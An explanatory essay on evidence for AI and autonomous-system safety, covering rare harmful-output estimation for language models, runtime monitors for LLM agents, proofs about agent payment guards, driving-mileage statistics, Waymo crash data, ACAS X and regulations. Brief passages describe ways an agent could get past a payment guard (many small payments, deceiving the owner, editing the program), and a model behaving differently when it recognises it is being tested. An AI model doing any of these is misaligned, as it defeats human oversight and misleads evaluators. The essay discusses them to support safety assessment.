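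The method matched the results of plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies. But at a probability of one in 10,000, the 10,000 replies drawn by plain sampling would contain only one harmful reply on average, which is too few to check the smallest estimates closely. The method also needs access to the model's activations, which outsiders don't have for most commercial models.

Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, point out that such estimates come without a guarantee. They compute a guaranteed lower bound on the probability of a harmful reply. All possible replies to a prompt form a tree in which each branch is a token with a known probability. Their program searches this tree for harmful replies and adds up their probabilities. The total is a lower bound because unexplored branches can only raise it.

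For one harmful request to a model with 3 billion parameters, the program generated about 1,000 tokens and found a lower bound of about six in 10 million on the probability of a harmful reply. Plain sampling with the same number of tokens found no harmful reply, and its Clopper-Pearson upper limit was 4.9%, about 80,000 times the lower bound. The true probability could lie anywhere between the two. The lower bound shows that the model isn't perfectly safe, but a safety claim needs a low upper bound. The check for harm was also only a list of forbidden words, so a reply that used one in a warning would count as harmful.

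In other cases, the rarity comes from the prompt. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied very small models, with one to four layers, that always output the most likely next token. They fed these models random strings, such as fragments of Python code, and estimated how often a particular token would come out. They used 4.3 billion strings per test to find tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They then limited each estimation method to about 65,000 model runs, too few for plain sampling to give a useful estimate.

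Two of their methods use importance sampling, relying on the model's gradients to find strings that make the target token more likely. Another, quadratic logit decomposition, records the activations just before the output instead of searching for such strings. It splits each activation into two uncorrelated parts and combines every first part with every second part. About 65,000 real activations can produce 4.3 billion artificial ones this way, but the estimate is reliable only if the two parts are independent, which is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated.

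Importance sampling was the most accurate method in these tests. Wu and Hilton still want more methods that don't search for inputs that produce the output, because that search can be hopeless. For example, if a model computed a cryptographic hash of its input, nobody could find an input that produced a chosen output, but it would be easy to estimate that output's probability by treating the hash as random.

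The ranking also depends on how the errors are scored. Wu and Hilton's scoring formula can't handle estimates of zero, and many were zero, so they first adjusted each method's results using the true probabilities, which an engineer wouldn't know. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, reused the same benchmark with a score that needs no such adjustment. Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens, and quadratic logit decomposition tended to overestimate. Their own method, which applies multilevel splitting to the activations, gave estimates that were less biased but more scattered.

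Wu and Hilton's formula scores an estimate q of a true probability p as p/q − ln(p/q) − 1. The penalty is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. Quadratic logit decomposition beat splitting under this score because it tends to overestimate. Under scores that treat both errors about equally, splitting did as well or better. A cautious safety auditor might reasonably prefer the method that overestimates. The reference values are themselves rough for the rarest tokens, because a token with a probability of one in a billion appears only about four times in 4.3 billion strings.

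*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates how bad the worst prompt will be after release, which is closer to what a company needs to know. It measures how likely each test prompt is to produce the harmful behaviour, then uses extreme value theory to extrapolate from the worst of them to a much larger number of prompts. As a simplified example, suppose the worst of 100 prompts has a one in a million chance of a harmful reply, and the worst of 1,000 has a one in 100,000 chance. If that chance keeps growing tenfold with every tenfold increase in prompts, the worst of a million will have a 1% chance.

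The forecasts come without uncertainty estimates, and they depend on the test prompts resembling later ones. Angell and colleagues feed their own probability estimates into a forecast of this type and report accurate predictions of average and worst-case harm on new requests.

### Markov models from agent logs

The harm an agent causes often builds up over many steps. A household robot may turn on the stove, then leave the kitchen to fetch a parcel, and neither action is dangerous by itself. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) predicts such failures with a Markov chain learned from records of the agent's behaviour. An expert chooses a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen, and each combination of answers is a state. The program counts how often the agent moves from one state to another. In the paper's example, the agent turned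 on the stove in 31 of the 184 steps that began in the kitchen with the stove off, a probability of 16.8%.

While the agent works, the monitor looks up the probability, calculated with PRISM, that it will stay safe from its current state. If this falls below a threshold, the monitor either stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt. Wang and colleagues tried both on simulated household tasks, with an agent that used OpenAI's GPT-4o mini:

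| Response to predicted danger | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop the agent | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop the agent | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Add a warning | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Stopping the agent at the stricter threshold prevents nearly all unsafe runs, but it also prevents most of the useful work. The warning is a better compromise, although one run in seven was still unsafe.

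The measured drop in unsafe runs doesn't make the predicted probabilities reliable. The researchers learned each chain from 30 runs, but they calculated that they would need between 530 and 100,000 runs to guarantee, at 95% confidence, that the predictions for these household tasks are within 10 percentage points. They say they used so few runs to see whether the monitor would be useful with realistic amounts of data.

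If the chain's states leave out something important, more runs wouldn't make up for it. The chain records only the chosen facts, but a language model's next action can depend on anything in its conversation so far, such as an instruction to hurry given ten steps earlier. The chain also describes how the agent behaved without warnings, so its predictions may be wrong once a warning is in the prompt.

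### Proofs about the code around the model

Suppose an agent can request payments, but an ordinary program carries them out and refuses any payment above £100 unless the owner has pressed a button. An engineer can prove that the program follows this rule. The proof holds whatever text the model produces, even if an attacker has tricked it, for the same reason that a proved backup controller doesn't need a proof about the main controller.

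Such a proof covers only what the rule mentions. The agent could still make 50 payments of £99, or mislead the owner into pressing the button. A daily limit would prevent the repeated payments, but no property of the payment program can rule out the deception. The engineer also has to make sure the agent has no other route to the bank account, such as permission to edit the payment program.

A language model can also write a controller instead of acting as one. In *Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems*, Arya, Mora and colleagues (2026) had language models write lists of rules for a simulated robot that must visit three places on a grid in order. The robot has a 30% chance of slipping sideways on each move, and an obstacle patrols part of the grid. PRISM checks each list against probabilistic requirements, and the language model receives a report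 of where and why the list fails. In one example, a robot following the rules reached the second place before the third with a probability of 0.793, below the required 0.8. After more rounds of generation, a new list raised the probability to 0.822.

PRISM verified the rule lists written by Claude Haiku 5.5 on 91% of new random grids and 89% of new grids from three patterned families, compared with 77% and 60% for controllers trained by reinforcement learning. Checking a stored list on a new grid took a median of 2.7 seconds, while generating one took 808 seconds. The robot uses a list on a map only after PRISM has verified it for that map, so a mistake by the language model causes a delay but doesn't produce a false guarantee.

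PRISM couldn't verify any of the controllers the researchers tried on long games of Pac-Man, including the rule lists. The test was strict, since for games of length 50 the permitted risk of being caught was less than one percentage point above the lowest achievable. The grid requirements were much looser, allowing a verified robot to hit the moving obstacle in up to 30% of runs on each leg of its route.

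### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a similar arrangement for AI systems in general, including very capable ones. It has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world, a specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification in that world model. The guarantee can be quantitative, such as an upper limit on the probability of harm.

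Arya and colleagues have all three parts on a small scale, with the grid as the world model. But they assume that their model of the grid is exact, and nobody has an exact model of the world in which an office assistant works. To bound the harm from an email, the world model would have to predict what people do after reading it. Seshia and colleagues doubted that anyone could list all the variables that matter to a car in traffic, and far more variables matter to an assistant that deals with people's money, health and work. "Harm" would also need a mathematical definition. If the world model or the definition were wrong, the proof would still be valid but would not apply to the real world.

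The world model doesn't have to be exact if it errs on the side of caution. It can use probability ranges instead of exact values or, as He and colleagues describe, treat people as adversaries who try to defeat the safety measures. But this leads to the same problem as with the pedestrian on the pavement, because if any recipient might misuse any email, the verifier will reject every assistant that can send one. He and colleagues consider methods based on explicit models too conservative for complex environments, and prefer to describe the environment with a probability distribution and sample from it. That makes the calculation easier, but someone still has to find the right distribution.

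A more promising reply is to limit the guarantee to tasks for which engineers already trust their models, such as controlling a well-understood machine. AI can also reduce the labour, as it did with ScenicProver's drone proofs, but it helps much more with proofs than with world models, because no program can reject a faulty description of how people behave the way Lean rejects a faulty proof. Even for their grids, Arya and colleagues had to write the rules' vocabulary by hand, and they leave having a language model do this to future work.

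### Choosing a distribution of use

Engineers testing a car can at least start from maps, traffic counts and crash records, but there is no agreed equivalent for a general-purpose assistant. If two companies each reported a failure rate of 0.1% after testing their assistants on entirely different requests, the figures wouldn't be comparable. Using the same topics wouldn't be enough to make them comparable, because Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request can change the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude, even when the rewording isn't meant to get round the model's safety training.

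*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* suggests building test sets of prompts from records of past use, or running small trials before release, in the hope that old requests represent new ones. This is less likely to work when the agent gains a new ability, since people will give it tasks they never gave its predecessor. A model may also behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested, so its test results may not represent its behaviour in use.

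Users also adapt to the model's answers. If a model gives a harmful reply to some request 0.1% of the time, a user who asks 1,000 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one. When someone finds a wording that produces harmful replies, others can copy it, so a wording too rare to appear in any test can become common after release.

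## How much safety can this evidence show, and what do regulators accept?

The amount of testing a system needs depends on how rarely it may fail. He and colleagues cite limits of one failure in 10,000 items for robots that handle objects and one in a billion flight hours for aircraft. For cars, the usual comparison is with human drivers. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, use US figures for 2013: 77 reported injuries and 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The zero-failure rule gives the least testing that could support each limit at 95% confidence:

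| Limit | Failure-free testing | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Robot: 1 failure in 10,000 items | 30,000 items | 3.5 days at ten seconds per item |
| Car: 77 injuries per 100 million miles | 3.9 million miles | 2 months with 100 cars |
| Car: 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles | 275 million miles | 12.5 years with 100 cars |
| Aircraft: 1 failure in a billion flight hours | 3 billion hours | 34 years with 10,000 aircraft |

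The times for cars assume that all 100 drive day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour.

### Hundreds of millions of miles

Kalra and Paddock treat each mile as a separate trial. At the human rate, the probability R of getting through a mile without a death is 0.9999999891, so the number of failure-free miles is

n = ln(1 − 0.95)/ln(R) ≈ 275 million.

One death during the test raises the requirement to 435 million miles, and two raise it to 578 million. Estimating the death rate to within 20% requires about 8.8 billion miles, enough to observe about 96 deaths. If the car is 20% safer than human drivers, a test needs 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing that it is safer. The 100 cars would take more than 500 years to drive that far. Kalra and Paddock conclude that test driving alone cannot establish a low death rate before cars go on sale.

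The billions of miles are needed for a car that is only slightly safer than human drivers. A car whose true death rate was a fifth of the human rate would have an 87% chance of finishing 578 million miles with at most two deaths, which is few enough to show that its rate is lower than the human rate.

The human rate also changes. According to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026), it rose from 1.11 to 1.37 deaths per 100 million miles during the pandemic, when there was less traffic but some people drove more dangerously. Against the higher figure, 219 million failure-free miles would be enough, a fifth fewer than in Kalra and Paddock's example, even though the car is the same.

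### One failure in a billion hours

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider an even stricter limit for aircraft computers. The probability of failure during a ten-hour flight must be no more than one in a billion, or about one failure in ten billion hours. Engineers running 10,000 copies of such a computer continuously would wait 114 years on average for the first failure, and one failure would give only a rough estimate of the rate.

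Even if a program improves steadily as engineers fix its bugs, reaching the required reliability can take impractically long. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from an earlier experiment, in which one program's failure probability per input fell from 98% to 0.08% as programmers removed bugs. If the trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the required level. At ten inputs per second, the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

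A simulator running 1,000 times faster than real time on each of 10,000 computers could cover three billion flight hours in 12.5 days. But its results would support the claim only if its errors changed the estimated failure rate by less than one failure per billion hours, and checking that against real flights would again require more flight hours than are available.

Aviation authorities avoid this problem by not requiring a measured failure rate for software. They apply the one-in-a-billion limit to the aircraft's systems, and for the code they rely on DO-178C, a standard for how developers specify, write, review and test software. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood calls the reliability levels that anyone can justify scientifically "relatively modest". *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that IEC 61508, a standard for industrial safety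 systems, highly recommends probabilistic testing for its most critical category of software, but also acknowledges that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

### Adding prior evidence

Kalra and Paddock's calculation uses only the test results, whereas Bayesian methods also use what engineers knew before the test. The engineer starts with a probability distribution over the failure rate, based on proofs, design reviews and earlier tests, and updates it as results come in. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) applies a cautious version to cars. The engineer states only the few beliefs she can defend, and the calculation uses the least favourable distribution that fits them.

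Suppose she believes with probability θ that the car will never be involved in a death, and has no other information. In the least favourable case, the remaining probability sits just above the human death rate L, because that is the unacceptable rate most likely to produce a clean record. After n miles without a death, the probability that the car is worse than a human driver is then

(1 − θ)e^(−nL) / (θ + (1 − θ)e^(−nL)).

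Setting this to 5% gives the mileage she needs:

| Prior probability θ | Miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 10% | 472 million |
| 50% | 270 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | 0 |

Raising θ from 50% to 90% reduces the driving she needs by about 200 million miles, and at 95% she has assumed what she wanted to show. The method doesn't require a rate of exactly zero, which is implausible for a car because other drivers can always hit it. If she is 90% sure that the rate is at most a tenth of the human one, she needs 76 million miles instead of 69 million.

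At the failure rates aviation requires, confidence that a system is safe comes almost entirely from the prior, which is what the engineer believed before testing. An engineer might start out 90% sure that a flight computer has no dangerous fault. After running it for 10,000 hours without a failure, the engineer can be 90.0001% sure that it meets a limit of one failure in a billion hours.

A proof can justify a high θ only to the extent that its model and specification are right. For a car with a proved braking rule and a trained pedestrian detector, θ has to cover the detector too, and it is hard to see what evidence short of extensive testing would support a θ of 90%. The Bayesian reply to Kalra and Paddock is mathematically sound, but it helps most with simple components that engineers have analysed completely.

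### What driverless fleets have shown

Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Alphabet, has now driven almost as far as Kalra and Paddock's minimum. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to the end of June 2026, and compares its crashes with those of human drivers on surface streets in the same areas. Its percentages imply these counts:

| Crashes involving | Waymo | Expected at the human rate | Reduction |
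|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% |
| An airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% |

These differences are far too large to be chance, but the evidence on deaths is weaker. At the national rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, about three people would have died over this distance, so even zero deaths would have fallen just short of showing that Waymo's rate is lower. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell and died after another car hit them. With one death, the upper bound on Waymo's rate is 1.75 per 100 million miles. Waymo acknowledges that it has too few miles to test deaths separately. Deaths have probably fallen along with serious injuries, but three crashes are too few to show whether the share that kill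 someone has stayed the same.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, has done its own comparison of driverless cars and human drivers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) reviewed federal crash reports for driverless cars from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each incident to the police. They did this because companies had to report even trivial contact, while people often don't report real crashes. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers by this standard, and rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often. The reports contained no deaths, but the comparison covered only about 50 million Waymo miles. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had a 58% chance of driving that far without a death.

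The two analyses disagree about where Waymo does best. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports that the IIHS found 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix but only 35% fewer in San Francisco. Waymo reports 71% fewer injury crashes in Phoenix and 90% fewer in San Francisco. The IIHS counted less serious crashes and covered an earlier period, and Waymo adjusts the human crash rate to match the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. Both analyses find a large overall benefit, but the estimate for a particular city depends on the method. Waymo also raises the human injury crash rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that it assumes go unreported. Without that adjustment, its overall reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%.

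Critics quoted by Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object that the human fleet includes old cars and distracted drivers, so the comparison may mainly show the value of automatic emergency braking. Old cars don't seem to explain much of the difference, because in a study Waymo cites of insurance claims over 25 million miles, its cars had 90% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the IIHS study is also limited because driverless cars often travel empty, so there are fewer people in them to injure. Waymo replies that its airbag figures show a similar reduction, and airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside.

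Waymo's comparison has other gaps that are harder to close. It leaves out freeways and counts a crash only if something touched the Waymo car. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes an October 2025 crash that the comparison would exclude on both grounds. A Waymo car stopped in a freeway lane, another driver swerved around it and hit a pickup truck, and the truck fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Police data on human drivers also omit vehicles that nobody touched, so the comparison is even-handed, but it doesn't measure this kind of harm for either Waymo or human drivers.

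The figures also pool many versions of Waymo's software, and they don't cover its competitors. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) notes that researchers can calculate crash rates only for companies that publish their mileage. All of this evidence comes from cars that were already on public roads, so it arrived too late to inform the decision to allow them there.

### ACAS X: four kinds of evidence for one system

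Aviation engineers had to assemble their evidence in advance for ACAS X, the successor to the system that tells airline pilots to climb or descend when a collision is close. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) describes how MIT Lincoln Laboratory derived the new system's rules by optimisation. The laboratory modelled an encounter as a Markov decision process, whose state includes the difference in altitude, both aircraft's vertical speeds and the time until they are close horizontally. The model assigns a high penalty to a near mid-air collision, in which the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, and a low penalty to an alert. A program works backwards through the model and stores the expected penalty for each advisory in a large table. In flight, the system looks up the current state and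 chooses the advisory with the lowest expected penalty.

Suppose a near collision carries a penalty of 1 and an alert carries a penalty of 0.01. An alert that lowers the probability of a near collision from 0.4% to 0.1% would reduce the expected penalty by 0.003, which is less than the 0.01 it adds, so the system waits. The resulting logic is the best for that model and those penalties, but by design it leaves some risk in place to avoid bothering pilots.

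In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) proved general conditions under which an advisory is certain to work, using hybrid-system proof, which covers continuous motion and discrete decisions together. For example, suppose two aircraft are flying level at the same altitude and one is told to climb at 1,500 feet per minute. If its pilot reacts after 5 seconds and accelerates upwards at a quarter of g, the aircraft has gained 100 feet about 10.6 seconds after the instruction. The advisory is therefore safe if the two aircraft take at least that long to come within 500 feet of each other horizontally. Jeannin and colleagues compared their conditions with the advisories in a version of the real system and found that, in some states, the system's advisory did not meet the condition for safety.

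Such a conflict doesn't always lead to a collision, because the system can issue a stronger advisory a second later. Engineers can still use it to identify exactly which states to examine. The proof is also limited because it assumes that the pilot complies and that the other aircraft moves in a restricted way.

Simulation covered the behaviour that the proof's assumptions excluded. Lincoln Laboratory built statistical models of encounters from radar recordings. In simulations using these models, ACAS X produced fewer near collisions and fewer alerts than the existing system. Lee and colleagues' adaptive stress testing still found near collisions in ACAS X prototypes. The two results are compatible, because a system can be safer than its predecessor and still fail.

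None of these methods showed a failure rate as low as one in a billion, but a system of last resort doesn't need a rate that low. Suppose that without the system, two aircraft would come dangerously close once in ten million flight hours, and that the system prevents nine out of ten of those cases. The rate then falls to once in 100 million hours. A few thousand simulated encounters are enough to measure a success rate of nine in ten, provided the encounter model is realistic. The rate without the system has to come from traffic records.

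The standardised versions of ACAS X use numerical tables, not neural networks. The 45 networks in the ACAS Xu benchmark are a compressed research copy of an early table, which took up more than 2 gigabytes. The collisions that Bak and Tran found are therefore faults in that copy and don't show that the deployed logic shares them.

### What the rules ask for

For cars, regulators mostly ask for a safety case instead of setting a failure rate that a company must demonstrate. A safety case is a structured argument that the vehicle is safe enough, with evidence for each step. For the car and the pedestrian, a company might cite a proof that the braking rule is correct and a statistical bound to show that the detector rarely misses a pedestrian. It would also have to argue that the simulator used to obtain that bound is accurate. An auditor then judges whether the steps support the conclusion.

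| Rules | Status | Evidence from simulation | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26 | Adopted 24 June 2026 | Virtual test tools must meet credibility criteria | No unreasonable risk; at least as safe as a competent and careful driver |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Adopted August 2022 | Manufacturers must validate their tools, including against physical tests | No unreasonable risk; suggests one death in ten million hours |
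| ISO 21448 | Voluntary standard, published 2022 | Manufacturers must justify that a simulation suits its purpose | Manufacturers set and justify their own criteria |
| UL 4600 | Voluntary standard, third edition 2023 | The safety case must defend the simulation's validity | The safety case must argue that it is acceptable; no number |
| European aviation guidance on machine learning | Second issue 2024; formal proposal 2025 | Training and test data must represent operating conditions | Further safeguards where the evidence about the learned part is incomplete |

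The UN rules are the newest, and they have two versions because countries belong to different treaties. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* explains that members of a 1958 agreement will recognise one another's approvals under Regulation No. 185, which a UN official expects to enter into force in January 2027. The United States, China and Canada voted for the same requirements under a 1998 agreement, which does not include mutual recognition. Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that Canada must still write the requirements into its own law before they are binding there.

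Manufacturers must combine simulation, track tests and road tests, submit to audits of how they manage safety, and monitor their vehicles after release. According to a report from the negotiations on GlobalAutoRegs, the rules rely more on these elements than on strict pass-or-fail tests. The rules also ban systems that modify themselves by learning while the vehicle is driving. This removes one difficulty that Seshia and colleagues raised, though a manufacturer can still retrain a system and release an update.

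A "competent and careful" driver is a higher standard than an average one. Waymo's crash statistics don't directly show whether its cars meet that standard, because they compare the cars with everyone on the road, including drunk and distracted drivers. Waymo does use a model of an unimpaired, attentive driver when it tests how its software avoids collisions. But nobody knows how many miles such people drive, so nobody can calculate their crash rate.

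The EU regulation comes closest to setting a numerical requirement. It gives one death in ten million hours of operation as an indicative target, but lets manufacturers use other measures if they can show that the risk is reasonable. At 25 miles per hour, the target equals 0.4 deaths per 100 million miles, well under half the human rate that Kalra and Paddock used. To show by driving alone that a system meets the target, a manufacturer would need at least 750 million miles without a death, which none could complete before release.

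ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a component failing, such as a detector missing a pedestrian in glare. Under the standard, manufacturers classify situations by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known, then reduce both the known and unknown hazardous situations until the remaining risk meets their criteria. The unknown ones are harder to reduce because a test distribution can only contain situations that somebody thought to include or happened to record. UL 4600 addresses the same problem with long lists of topics that a safety case must cover, and with measurements during operation that should reveal wrong assumptions in the safety case.

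The European Union Aviation Safety Agency is more restrictive. Its guidance covers machine learning that assists people or works in a team with them, and excludes systems that keep learning in service. Developers must define the operating conditions, show that their data cover them, and estimate how well performance on those data will carry over to new cases. In November 2025 the agency began consulting on a proposal to turn this approach into formal specifications.

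How strict the safety-case rules are in practice will depend on the auditors. To show that a simulation is credible, an auditor could accept a few test-track comparisons, like the 23 reported runs at GoMentum, or require a statistical bound on the simulator's error over the whole operational design domain. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, a statement from the international motoring federation (FIA), calls the UN rules the beginning of an evolving framework and warns against treating them as a definitive validation of the technology.
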